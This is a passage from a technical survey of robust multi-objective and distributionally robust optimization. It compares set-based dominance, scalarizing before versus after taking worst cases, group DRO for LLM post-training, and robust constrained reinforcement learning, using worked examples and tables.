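where C is the ordering cone that encodes the developer's preferences. For the developer who scores models by one loss plus half of the other, A dominates (c, c) as soon as c reaches 3.67 instead of 5, so the undecided range shrinks to 3 ≤ c < 3.67. The rule needs no least upper bound, so it works with any number of scores, including more scores than objectives.

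La Torre and colleagues apply such orderings to set-valued probabilities, which they had introduced to robust optimization in an earlier paper. In *Generalized Robust Optimization using the Notion of Set-Valued Probability* (La Torre, Mendivil and Rocca, 2025), the probability of an event is a convex set instead of a number. For example, the interval $[-\mu_1(E),\,\mu_2(E)]$ records the probability of event E under two distributions, μ₁ and μ₂, with a minus sign on the first to keep them apart. The expected value of a non-negative loss is then also an interval, from minus the expected loss under μ₁ to the expected loss under μ₂.

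The 2025 paper counts one decision as better than another if its expected set lies inside the other's. Let μ₁ be source s1 and μ₂ be source s2. On task 1, A's interval is [−1, 5] and B's is [−4, 4], so neither contains the other. Inclusion is equivalent to Pareto dominance with a separate objective for each distribution, which is much stricter than requiring a lower worst case. With the cone C = [0, ∞), only the upper end counts, so B ranks ahead of A because its loss on s2 is lower. The cone therefore determines both which distributions matter and how the losses trade off.

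Unlike a coherent risk vector, a set-valued risk measure can keep the losses linked. Hitaj and colleagues define the risk as the convex hull of the expected loss vectors together with everything below it, and prove that it satisfies set versions of the usual conditions. Adding a fixed amount to the losses moves the set by that amount, higher losses never give a lower set, and the risk of an average of two positions is never higher than the average of their risks. Because the definition includes the convex hull, this measure treats mixtures of distributions as possible.

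### The cost of comparing sets

With a short list of trained models and finitely many scenarios, set-based comparison is easy because one can check each pair of models. Hull-based comparison requires solving a small linear program for each of the challenger's scenario vectors, to look for a mixture of the other model's vectors that is at least as high on every objective.

Searching over all possible models is much harder. With one objective, a standard device called the epigraph form minimizes a limit y subject to the condition that the loss never exceeds y under any permitted shift. Eichfelder and Quintana extend this to several objectives by using limit vectors. A limit vector y is valid for a model if no shift pushes the model above y on every objective at once:

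$$\min_j\big\{f_j(x,u)-y_j\big\}\le 0\quad\text{for every scenario }u.$$

For A, the limit (3, 3) is valid when mixtures are possible, because A's losses add up to 6 and cannot both exceed 3. If s1 and s2 can only occur alone, even (1, 1) is valid, because one of A's losses is always 1. No limit that low on both tasks is valid for C, so C does not dominate A in that case.

One limit vector cannot describe a whole set, so Eichfelder and Quintana choose the model and p limit vectors together, minimizing the vectors' entries. This gives an ordinary multi-objective problem with p × m entries to minimize. Every model that is weakly Pareto-optimal in that problem is also weakly Pareto-optimal by set-based comparison, and increasing p never excludes a model already found. Eichfelder and Quintana prove that the method finds every model that is weakly Pareto-optimal by set-based comparison when p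 is one less than the number of models or, under mild conditions, when p is m raised to the number of scenarios. If each objective has its own separate shift, p = m is enough.

With two objectives, the boundary between valid and invalid limits is a staircase with at most one more corner than there are scenarios. For the 27 scenarios of the proton therapy problem, 28 limit vectors are therefore enough, far fewer than the 134 million or so given by the second of these formulas. None of these finite guarantees applies under a common shift when the ambiguity set is continuous and the model is a neural network. Every permitted distribution then adds a constraint, and requiring at least one loss to stay within its limit is not a convex condition, even if the losses are convex.

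Chlumsky-Harttmann and colleagues observed in 2023 that there were few concrete methods for finding robust solutions, and that earlier scalarization approaches could find only some of these solutions. Their algorithms use the worst case for each objective separately.

Machine learning researchers have made set-based comparison manageable by restricting the shape of the sets. In *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*, Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026) represent a model with one loss as an interval, from its average loss on the easiest part of the data to its average loss on the hardest part. With two criteria, such as prediction loss and a fairness measure, the interval becomes a rectangle. One interval or rectangle is at least as good as another if its lower and upper ends are no higher on any criterion, so training becomes an ordinary multi-objective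 problem, with two objectives for an interval and four for a rectangle. They train with a multi-gradient method and pick a solution at the "knee" of the Pareto front, where it bends most sharply. In their experiments with shifted data, these models were more robust than models trained on average loss and varied less between test runs, with competitive accuracy.

With two criteria, the simplification has a drawback, because the upper corner of a rectangle is again the per-objective worst case. For A this corner is (5, 5), which no common shift can produce. A and B remain incomparable under the rectangle rule, but only because A's lower corner is (1, 1), a pair of best cases that no common shift can produce either.

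## Does it matter whether the objectives are combined before or after taking the worst case?

Comparing whole sets of loss vectors takes a lot of computation. A common way to avoid this is to add the losses together with fixed weights and apply ordinary DRO to the total. A developer could also find each objective's worst-case risk first and then take their weighted sum. The two procedures can pick different models even with the same weights and ambiguity set.

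### The worst case of a weighted sum

Suppose that all the objectives face the same distribution Q and that no weight is negative. The worst case of the weighted sum is then at most the weighted sum of the worst cases:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i(\theta;\xi)]\ \le\ \sum_i w_i\,R^i(\theta).$$

The inequality holds because, under any permitted Q, each expected loss is at most that objective's worst-case risk. The weighted sum of the expected losses is therefore at most the weighted sum of the worst-case risks. Since this is true for every permitted Q, it is also true for the supremum over Q.

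If some distribution attains the supremum on the left, the two sides are equal exactly when that distribution is worst for every objective with a positive weight. No term on the left can exceed its counterpart on the right, so the other terms cannot offset a shortfall in one. The two sides are also equal whenever the distribution for each objective can vary separately, because each term can then have its own worst distribution.

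For models A and B on shared data, with equal weights and any mixture of the two sources, the order decides which model wins.

| Procedure | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the losses, then take the worst case | 3 | 4 | A |
| Take the worst cases, then combine them | 5 | 4 | B |

With weights that add up to 1, A's worst combined loss is 3 + 2|w₁ − w₂|, as in the earlier test of dominance with weighted sums. A is therefore the better choice when the losses are combined before taking the worst case and the weight on task 1 is between 0.25 and 0.75. If they are combined afterward, B is better at every weight.

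Combining the objectives before taking the worst case suits someone who measures both losses in the same unit and cares about their total. The figure of 3 is misleading for someone who has a firm limit on each loss.

Combining first can also give weak protection when there are many objectives. For a chi-squared ball small enough for the earlier formula to hold, the worst case of the combined loss is its mean plus √ρ times its standard deviation. Combining last replaces that standard deviation with the weighted average of the separate standard deviations, which is never smaller. With 25 uncorrelated losses of equal weight and equal standard deviation, the standard deviation of the average is a fifth of each loss's own. Under the distribution that is worst for the average, each loss rises by only a fifth of its own worst-case increase, so training on the average never exposes any task to a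 shift close to its own worst.

The inequality carries over to penalized risks if the weights add up to 1, but equality becomes rarer. Suppose two equally weighted losses are perfectly correlated, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Over a small chi-squared ball, the same distribution is worst for both, so the order makes no difference. With a chi-squared penalty and a large λ, combining the losses before taking the worst case adds 4/(4λ) to the mean, while combining them afterward adds 5/(4λ), because the worst-case distribution shifts further for the more variable loss.

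Yang and colleagues contrast their method with "scalarized DRO", which applies a fixed set of weights instead of preserving the trade-offs between objectives. But for any one set of weights, the two methods give the same total if scalarized DRO keeps a separate distribution for each task and weights the penalties as well as the losses. They differ if scalarized DRO instead adds up the losses on each image and then reweights the images.

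### The largest loss

Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted loss, gives the same result in either order:

$$\max_i\ \alpha_i\Big(\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i]-z_i\Big)\;=\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \max_i\ \alpha_i\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i]-z_i\big).$$

Both sides equal the largest entry in a list with one entry for each pair of objective and distribution, or the supremum if no entry is largest. Searching the list by objective or by distribution gives the same result.

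With equal weights and zero reference values, this value is 5 for model A and 4 for B. B's value is lower for every choice of positive weights and reference values, because its worst-case risk is lower on both tasks. Chebyshev scalarization under a common shift will therefore never find A. A's value of 5 is at least realistic, because some common shifts give A a loss of 5 on one of the tasks.

The largest expected loss is not the same as the expected largest loss. In general,

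$$\max_i\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i(\theta;\xi)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\max_i\ \ell^i(\theta;\xi)\big].$$

Every data point from either source gives A a loss of 5 on one of the tasks, so its expected largest loss is 5 under every distribution. Its largest nominal expected loss is 3. B scores 4 by both measures, so B is better by the first measure and A by the second, even without any shift in the data. The expected largest loss is the right measure if one bad output makes the whole result unusable, as when a vehicle needs both a correct segmentation and a correct depth estimate for the same scene.

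A programmer can mix up the two quantities when writing a training program. Suppose that at each step the program averages each task's loss over a small random batch and then reduces whichever average is larger. It then minimizes the expected maximum of the batch averages. For A under the nominal mixture, this expected maximum is 5 with one data point per batch, 4 with two (a tie with B) and about 3.16 with a hundred.

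### Between the sum and the maximum

The weighted p-norm lies between these two scalarizations. With equal weights, the norm of two losses is

$$\Big(\tfrac12\big(\ell_1^{\,p}+\ell_2^{\,p}\big)\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Combining the objectives after taking the worst case gives A a value of 5 for every p, since both of its worst-case risks are 5, while combining them before gives values that rise towards 5.

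| p | Model A's worst norm | Model B's worst norm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 3.61 | 4 | A |
| 10 | 4.67 | 4 | B |
| Largest loss | 5.00 | 4 | B |

The choice changes when p is just above 3. As p increases, A's low loss of 1 on the other task matters less.

Bokrantz and Fredriksson used the same three values of p in their proton therapy experiment, combining the objectives first and varying the weights on the tumour and rectum objectives in even steps. Each plan sets 24,612 scanning times for the beam, and the plans for p = 1 are the weighted-average plans described earlier. At every weighting, the plans for p = 1 avoided scenarios that were poor for both objectives. The plans for p = 2 fell between those for p = 1 and p = 10.

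The dose from the equally weighted plans was mapped in three scenarios to check whether the region receiving at least 95% of the prescribed dose covered the tumour.

| Scenario | Plan for p = 1 | Plan for p = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | covers the tumour | covers the tumour |
| Shift to the left, front and feet | misses part of it | misses part of it |
| Shift to the right, back and head | covers the tumour | misses part of it |

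Bokrantz and Fredriksson explain that with p = 10 there is little incentive to improve tumour coverage beyond its level in the worst scenario, even where doing so would not harm the rectum. With p = 1, the tumour objective still counts in scenarios where the rectum objective is worse, so those plans use the harmless extra dose at the front of the tumour.

The weighted sum did penalize large errors in this experiment, because each objective squares the dose errors before adding them up. A sum of objectives without this penalty might have done less well. Bokrantz and Fredriksson prefer p = 1 for this patient but do not claim it is always best. If the errors had affected each objective separately, the choice of p would have mattered no more than in a problem without uncertainty.

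### Training for the worst group

Group DRO trains a model to minimize its largest average loss over several known groups of data, such as languages or demographic groups. It has one loss function and a distribution $P_g$ for each group g. *CTC-DRO* (2025), on speech recognition in several languages, gives the problem in two equivalent forms:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;\xi)]\;=\;\min_\theta\ \sup_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;\xi)],$$

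where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The second form is ordinary DRO over all mixtures of the groups. As *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes, the worst mixture can always be a single group, just as it could be a single scenario in the example of fog, snow and darkness. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) recovers group DRO without mixtures, for groups of equal size. Its ambiguity set allows only distributions that preserve the pairwise distances between data points, and the paper chooses those distances so that only the groups themselves qualify.

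If each group's loss is a separate objective, the first form is Chebyshev scalarization with equal weights and zero reference values. *A Steepest Gradient Method with Nonmonotone Adaptive Step-sizes* (2025) reduces a general list of objectives in the same way. Here a single maximum over groups both takes the worst case and combines the objectives, so neither step comes before the other.

The result is one model, not a Pareto front. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) also treats group losses as objectives, and states that if they are strongly convex, varying the weights of their sum traces the whole front, up to its limit points. Minimizing the largest loss targets the worst-off group and often narrows the gap between groups. Like other uses of Chebyshev scalarization, it can also return a dominated model, since models with group losses of (3, 1) and (3, 2) tie even though the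 first dominates the second.

Researchers have recently applied group DRO to the post-training of language models, the stage that follows pretraining on general text. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to move training effort from problems the model already solves to harder ones, mainly to avoid wasting computation.

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to protect the weakest of several data sources. The method keeps a running average of each source's loss, weighted toward recent batches. At each step it trains on the source with the highest sum of this average and a bonus, which is larger for sources it has not sampled lately. The worst source changed often, on average 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning and 20 times in reinforcement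 learning.

Across six main settings, the method had the highest minimum accuracy in five. In the two fine-tuning settings this came at a cost. Zang and colleagues tested these models on two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of following instructions, so the reported minimum and average also determine the higher score. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the scores were:

| How training chose between sources | Lower score (%) | Higher score (%) | Average (%) |
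|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 27.2 | 51.6 | 39.4 |
| By observed falls in loss | 27.7 | 53.7 | 40.7 |
| By the highest estimated loss (their method) | 28.5 | 47.3 | 37.9 |

Compared with the second method, their method gained 0.8 points on the lower score and lost 6.4 on the higher one. Few developers would accept that trade-off unless they cared almost entirely about the weakest result, and the 0.8-point gain is about the size of the variation between runs in another of their settings. On a test of common-sense questions with four sources, however, their method raised both the minimum, from 77.9% to 84.9%, and the average, from 84.1% to 87.7%, compared with uniform sampling.

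Zero reference values can be a poor choice when some sources are harder than others, because training then concentrates on a source whose loss cannot fall much further. AutoMixAlign, a rival method in these tests, instead measures how far each loss exceeds that of a model trained only on that source. This is close to using the best achievable losses as the reference values $z_i$, but it requires an extra model for every source. In the two settings where Zang and colleagues compared the two approaches, the better version of AutoMixAlign had a minimum accuracy 0.9 points higher in one and 0.05 points lower in the other.

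The order also matters in the theory of these methods. Earlier guarantees for group DRO use a measure that adds up each source's loss over all training steps and then takes the largest total. Zang and colleagues use a stricter measure, which takes the largest loss at each step and then adds these up. Suppose training alternates equally between a model with losses (1, 5) on two sources and one with losses (5, 1). Averaged over the steps, the earlier measure is 3, because each source has an average loss of 3, while the stricter measure is 5, because one of the sources has a loss of 5 at every step.

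Meeting the stricter guarantee takes more steps. For K sources and T steps, the average excess over the best achievable worst-source loss shrinks like $(K/T)^{1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. Under the earlier measure, the rate is $(K/T)^{1/2}$ and halving takes about four times as many. Zang and colleagues prove that no method can beat their $(K/T)^{1/4}$ rate using only the current batch's loss. Their upper bound assumes convex losses, so it does not cover the language models they trained.

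### One use or many

Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, offer a rule for choosing the order. They use "robustifying" to mean taking the worst case or any other summary of the uncertainty. They recommend robustifying first if a decision will be used many times and judged by overall figures, and scalarizing first if each individual use needs to go well.

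In the earlier example of hospitals with two types of scanner, model A has losses of (1, 5) or (5, 1). A regulator who looks up the worst hospital for each task will find losses of 5 and 5 for A but 4 and 4 for B, and so will prefer B. A hospital that averages its own two losses will get 3 from A and 4 from B, and so will prefer A. The rule fits this case, although the choice depends on who combines the losses, not on how often anyone uses the model.

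Their illustration uses averages instead of worst cases. Suppose a decision's outcome is 2 units above a target half the time and 2 units below it the other half. If we robustify first, we compare the average outcome with the target and get a distance of 0. If we scalarize first, we average the distances and get 2. With squared distance, scalarizing first gives the squared distance of the mean outcome from the target plus the variance of the outcome.

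Tu and colleagues apply this to a public dataset of 50 cake-baking experiments with six ingredients. They fit a statistical model that predicts calories, taste and browning from the recipe, and look for a cake with given values of all three. Robustifying first gives a recipe with 29% sugar, while scalarizing first gives one with 23% sugar and more chocolate and carrot, for which the predictions are less uncertain. They recommend the first recipe to someone who sells boxes of small cupcakes, where the average quality of a box matters, and the second to someone who sells individual cakes.

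The cupcake advice does not quite follow, because the uncertainty in this example is about what a given recipe produces, not about how one cake differs from the next. If the prediction for the sweeter recipe is wrong, it is wrong for every cupcake in the box, so the errors do not average out. The argument for taking the worst case first would apply if the variation came from the oven or the baker.

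In some cases the order makes no difference. Averaging gives the same result in either order when the objectives are combined as a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Taking the worst outcome gives the same result in either order when the objectives are combined by taking the largest weighted loss. The table also covers DRO and shows which order gives the higher loss when the results differ.

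| Summary of the uncertainty | Weighted sum | Largest weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | same | scalarizing first is higher |
| Worst loss | robustifying first is higher | same |
| Worst expected loss (DRO) | robustifying first is higher | same for expected losses; scalarizing first is higher if applied to each data point |

Scalarizing first is therefore less cautious for a weighted sum under DRO, but more cautious for the largest loss on each data point. Tu and colleagues also list a case where the two orders agree. It uses value at risk, the loss that a decision exceeds only with a chosen small probability, and requires a set of vectors in place of the single worst-case vector.

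Researchers in reinforcement learning have the same choice when an agent receives several kinds of reward. Tu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues that recommends scalarizing the expected total rewards if a policy will run many times and accumulate rewards, and taking the expectation of the scalarized total if it will run only a few times.

Scalarizing first also gives tighter bounds. Under any mixture of the two sources, the larger of model A's expected losses is between 3 and 5. Taking each loss's best and worst values separately gives a range from 1 to 5, because it allows both losses to be 1 at the same time. Tu and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between the best-case and worst-case Pareto fronts is never wider when one scalarizes first.

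Their second case study, the design of a rocket injector, does not test which order is better, because none of the competing methods robustified before scalarizing. The designer sets two features of the hydrogen supply, while two features of the oxygen supply vary in manufacture. Each method seeks a good front for three measures of performance and durability, judged by the average over the worst tenth of outcomes after scalarizing. Over 100 runs with 65 trial designs each, methods that allowed for the variation beat those that ignored it. Tu and colleagues' own method did best, but they scored every method by the measure that theirs optimizes.

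The argument for scalarizing first is stronger when someone can react after the uncertainty resolves. *Multicriteria Adjustable Robustness* (Halser, Finhold and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a building whose owner buys heating and cooling units now and decides how to run them once the weather and energy prices are known. Taking the worst case first assumes a separate reaction for each objective as well as a separate worst case. Suppose the owner can run a system in two ways, with cost and emissions of (1, 5) or (5, 1). Even with no uncertainty, choosing the best reaction for each objective gives (1, 1), which the system cannot achieve. The per-objective worst case can therefore be too optimistic when the owner can react, although it is a safe bound when nobody can.

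A weighted sum avoids this error because it requires one reaction for both objectives, and it bounds the weighted total in every scenario. But Halser and colleagues recommend it only to people who already know what trade-off they want. For everyone else, they prefer setting limits on all the objectives but one and minimizing the worst case of the remaining one.

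## Does turning one objective into a constraint remove the difficulty?

Halser and colleagues prefer to set limits on all the objectives but one, which suits safety requirements well. A hospital buying a diagnostic model may prefer to set a maximum rate of missed tumours and look for the model that meets it with the fewest false alarms, rather than trade one kind of error against the other at any fixed rate. It is clear whether a model stays within such a limit, even when one shift affects both objectives. The difficulty returns when training turns the limit into a penalty added to the other objective.

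### Limits and worst cases

The standard name for this approach is the ε-constraint method. With two objectives and protection against shifts, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ R^1(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}[\ell^2(\theta;\xi)]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }Q\in\mathcal{U}.$$

Constraining objective 2 under every permitted distribution is equivalent to the single constraint $R^2(\theta)\le\varepsilon$, because the limit holds under all of them exactly when it holds under the one that is worst for objective 2.

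This is true whether the shifts are common or separate. Under a common shift, per-objective worst cases were too pessimistic because they combined losses that cannot occur together. A limit on a single loss avoids this problem because it doesn't combine losses. Several limits avoid it too, since a model meets all of them under every distribution exactly when it meets each one under that limit's own worst distribution.

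Suppose the share of source s1 can be anything from 0 to 1, and the loss on task 2 must not exceed 4.5. Model A fails, because its loss on task 2 reaches 5 when all the data come from s1. Model B, whose loss is always 4, passes. The test needs a hard ambiguity set, because a penalized risk can be within the limit even when the loss before subtracting the penalty exceeds it. This happens for A with a penalty weight of 1.25.

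The constraint form doesn't help someone who would accept a trade-off between the losses. If the limit rises to 5, both models satisfy it, and the constraint form still selects B because B's worst-case risk on task 1 is 4 and A's is 5.

For the same reason, the method cannot find every solution that is Pareto-optimal by set-based comparison. A is one of these under a common shift of any size, but no choice of ε returns it, because B passes every limit that A passes and has a lower worst-case risk on the other task. Without uncertainty, varying ε recovers every Pareto-optimal solution, even when the problem is not convex. Bokrantz and Fredriksson cite a theorem by Ehrgott and colleagues that the method can find robust solutions in the set-based sense, and a counterexample showing that it can miss some.

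The positive half is easy to prove when the minimizer is unique. If another model dominated the minimizer under set-based comparison, each of that model's loss vectors would lie below one of the minimizer's. Its worst-case risk would then be no higher on either objective, so it would meet the limit and do at least as well on the minimized objective, which contradicts uniqueness.

### A Lagrangian with one adversary

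Gradient-based training usually handles a limit through a Lagrangian, which adds the excess over the limit to the objective, multiplied by a number ν ≥ 0. The multiplier ν acts as the price of a violation. A natural way to make this robust is to take the worst case of the whole expression:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^1(\theta;\xi)]+\nu\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^2(\theta;\xi)]-\varepsilon\big)\Big\}.$$

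A single adversary now chooses one distribution for both the objective and the limit. With ν = 1 and a limit of 4.5, A's score is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, because its losses always add up to 6, and B's score is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. A therefore has the better (lower) score even though it breaks the limit.

| Multiplier ν | Model A | Model B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 | B |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | A |
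| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | A |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | B |

A has the lower score for every ν between 1/3 and 3. When ν is below 1/3, the limit has little effect on the score, and B wins on task 1 alone. The penalty for a violation is large enough to rule A out only when ν is above 3.

*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) takes the worst case of the Lagrangian as a whole, because an earlier algorithm had made either the objective or the constraint robust, but not both.

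One repair is to give each term its own adversary, which yields $R^1(\theta)+\nu(R^2(\theta)-\varepsilon)$. A then scores 5 + 0.5ν and B scores 4 − 0.5ν, so B has the lower score at every ν. If the losses are convex in θ, so are the worst-case risks. If some model also satisfies the limit strictly, then by standard duality theory there is a multiplier for which the Lagrangian has the same optimal value as the constrained problem.

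The other repair keeps one adversary but replaces the excess $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^2]-\varepsilon$ with zero whenever it is negative, so that only violations count. The score of a model that meets the limit is then its worst-case risk on objective 1. B scores 4, and A scores at least 5 because its low loss on task 2 under some distributions no longer lowers its score. The multiplier still has to be large enough to outweigh whatever a model gains by breaking the limit.

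Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, use this second repair in reinforcement learning. Their adversary disturbs the agent's environment, as other drivers might when a car merges into a lane, and they point out that the disturbance that most reduces the reward need not be the most dangerous one. They prove that, if the agent can learn its environment fast enough, the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones in this total. However, the total covers only the disturbances that the algorithm generates, which may not be the ones that violate the limit most.

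In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, their agent kept its cost below the limit of 30, while a robust agent trained without the limit persistently exceeded it after about 1,000 episodes. The two agents earned similar rewards. The comparison shows that the penalty works, but not that it works better than a Lagrangian, which they did not test.

### When the agent's actions affect the data

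Reinforcement learning has produced most of the work on robust constraints. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, pays a cost, and moves to a new state with probabilities called the dynamics. A policy π says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. In a robust constrained process the dynamics can be any member of an ambiguity set. If $R_n(\pi)$ is the largest expected total of cost n under any permitted dynamics, with later costs discounted, the problem is

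$$\min_\pi\ R_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_n(\pi)\le b_n\ \text{ for } n=1,\dots,N.$$

All the costs depend on the same dynamics, so they share the same shift, and checking the limits against each cost's separate worst case is again exact. An early paper, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), accordingly used separate worst-case values for the reward and the safety measure. But even small problems are not convex here, because the policy affects which states the agent visits, and the worst dynamics depend on the policy.

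*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example of what goes wrong. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in the first state and a safety credit of 1 for each step in the second. In the first state, one action keeps it there and the other moves it to the second, but the move fails with a probability p between 0.25 and 0.75. From the second state, the agent always returns to the first. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the total reward and the total credit always add up to 2. The total reward is lowest when p = 0.25, and the total credit when p = 0.75.

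Suppose the worst-case credit must be at least 0.1. Ma and colleagues use a limit of 1, which no policy can meet, but their formulas also work for 0.1. The best policy attempts the move 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. Maximizing the Lagrangian doesn't produce this policy for any multiplier, even with separate adversaries, because the maximum is always at one of two extremes. Never attempting the move violates the constraint, and always attempting it lowers the worst-case reward to 1.455.

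If p were known, the possible pairs of reward and credit would lie on a straight line, and with a multiplier of 1 every policy would tie. Taking the worst case separately for reward and credit bends this line inward, so optimizing a weighted sum finds only its endpoints, as with the nonconvex front in the first section. The Lagrangian's optimal value is 1.755, slightly better than any such policy can achieve. An agent could reach that value by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start, to choose between the two endpoint policies, so the gap depends on which policies are allowed.

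### Replacing the sum with a maximum

Training can also fail even when the multiplier is right. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two possible dynamics and two actions. Suppose training starts from always taking the second action. A small move towards the first action lowers the objective under the dynamics that are worst for the objective, but raises the safety cost by the same amount under the dynamics that are worst for safety. The two gradients cancel, so training stops, although always taking the first action would give a lower Lagrangian. A slight change to the example makes this stopping point a strict local minimum. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Lagrangian there can exceed its minimum by about 17% of the largest possible total cost.

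Their remedy is the epigraph form, with the objective as one more limit, y:

$$\min_y\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\ \max\big\{R_0(\pi)-y,\ R_1(\pi)-b_1,\ \dots,\ R_N(\pi)-b_N\big\}\le 0.$$

For a given y, the inner problem minimizes the largest excess over any limit. Each gradient step uses only the gradient of the largest excess. An outer loop then raises y if an excess remains and lowers it otherwise, halving the search interval each time. One adversary is enough because taking the maximum over the limits before or after the worst case gives the same result.

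The method picks model B over model A when the limit on task 2 is 4.5. A exceeds that limit by 0.5, so its largest excess never falls below 0.5, while B's largest excess reaches zero at y = 4.

Kitamura and colleagues compared EpiRC-PGS with a Lagrangian method on randomly generated problems with five limits. They tested three settings, which used a set of five possible dynamics, a KL ambiguity set and, as a check, known dynamics. EpiRC-PGS quickly found policies that met the limits at low cost in all three. The Lagrangian method failed to do so with the KL set, and a version that averaged its past policies failed with the five dynamics. The researchers computed the true optimum only for known dynamics, where EpiRC-PGS nearly reached it. The results in the other two settings therefore don't show how close it came to the best possible cost.

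### The withdrawn guarantee

The 2024 paper also claimed that EpiRC-PGS always comes within ε of the optimum after a number of policy evaluations roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, but an erratum now withdraws this claim. The proof required that the inner problem have no suboptimal stopping points, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can have them.

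The error in the proof occurs where two entries of the maximum tie. When one entry is the largest, the maximum has that entry's gradient, but at a tie, any weighted average of the two gradients is also a subgradient. Gradients of −1 and 1 average to zero, even though the algorithm would move if it used either one alone. The proof assumed that the best choice among the separate gradients was also the best among their averages. In effect, the conflict that the maximum was meant to remove returns at ties.

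The counterexample has three states, two actions, a single cost and two possible dynamics that are mirror images. Always taking the second action costs 0.505 in the worst case, and always taking the first costs 0.1. If the agent switches to the first action in only one state, the cost falls under one set of dynamics but rises by more under the other, so every small change makes the worst case worse. Gradient descent that starts at the second action stays near it.

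The 2026 paper proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently on all instances unless P = NP. With several costs, the result holds even if the dynamics can shift independently for each state and action, a case that is easy to solve with only one cost. Deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is also NP-hard, even though in these problems an algorithm can efficiently calculate every worst-case cost of a given policy and compare it with the limits.

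Gradient descent does reach the optimum if every state can be a starting state and each policy has only one worst-case set of dynamics. That covers problems where the costs are uncertain but the dynamics are known. A constrained problem with uncertain dynamics can easily break the condition, because the objective and a limit may tie for the largest excess while having different worst-case dynamics. (For supervised learning with convex losses, the largest excess is itself convex, so it has no bad stopping points.)

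### Faster algorithms and their guarantees

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, keep the maximum but drop the search over y. Their algorithm, RNPG, divides the objective by a large constant C and minimizes

$$\max\Big\{\tfrac{1}{C}R_0(\pi),\ \ R_1(\pi)-b_1,\ \dots,\ R_N(\pi)-b_N\Big\}.$$

When a violation is larger than the scaled objective, it determines the maximum, so training reduces it first. Once the policy meets the limits, only the objective matters. The exact minimizer can still exceed a limit slightly, by an amount that shrinks as C grows. With C = 50, RNPG ran about two to six times faster than EpiRC-PGS on four test problems. On the one where a swimmer crosses increasingly dangerous water, RNPG met the safety limit and EpiRC-PGS did not.

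Its theoretical guarantee holds after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but assumes, among other things, that a single policy minimizes the maximum from every starting state. The guarantee predates the hardness result and covers dynamics that shift independently for each state and action. If the guarantee is correct, its assumptions must exclude the hard instances.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, also avoids adding gradients. If the policy violates a limit, RRPO works to reduce that violation; otherwise, it improves the objective. It keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. Its guarantee allows an error in both the reward and the limits. This error grows with the size of the ambiguity set and does not shrink with more training, so the guarantee is weakest for large shifts. An earlier version omitted this error term, which Ma and colleagues added after reviewers'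 discussion exposed a mistake in the proof. In a grid world where the agent could slip, RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe, while a method that ignored slipping during training took the shortest path.

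## What other definitions of a robust Pareto solution have been proposed?

Per-objective worst cases, set-based comparison and limits all judge a model by how large its losses can get. Other definitions use, for example, how often a model is Pareto-optimal or how far it falls short of the best alternative. Some of them reverse the ranking of models A and B. As before, A has losses of (1, 5) on source s1 and (5, 1) on source s2, and B has losses of (4, 4) on both.

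### Optimal under one distribution, or under all

The oldest of these definitions, according to Chlumsky-Harttmann and colleagues, apply ordinary Pareto dominance to one distribution at a time. Let X(Q) be the set of models that are Pareto-optimal when the data follow Q. A model is flimsily robust efficient if it belongs to X(Q) for at least one permitted Q, and highly robust efficient if it belongs to X(Q) for all of them:

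$$\theta\in\bigcup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}X(Q)\quad\text{(flimsily)},\qquad \theta\in\bigcap_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}X(Q)\quad\text{(highly)}.$$

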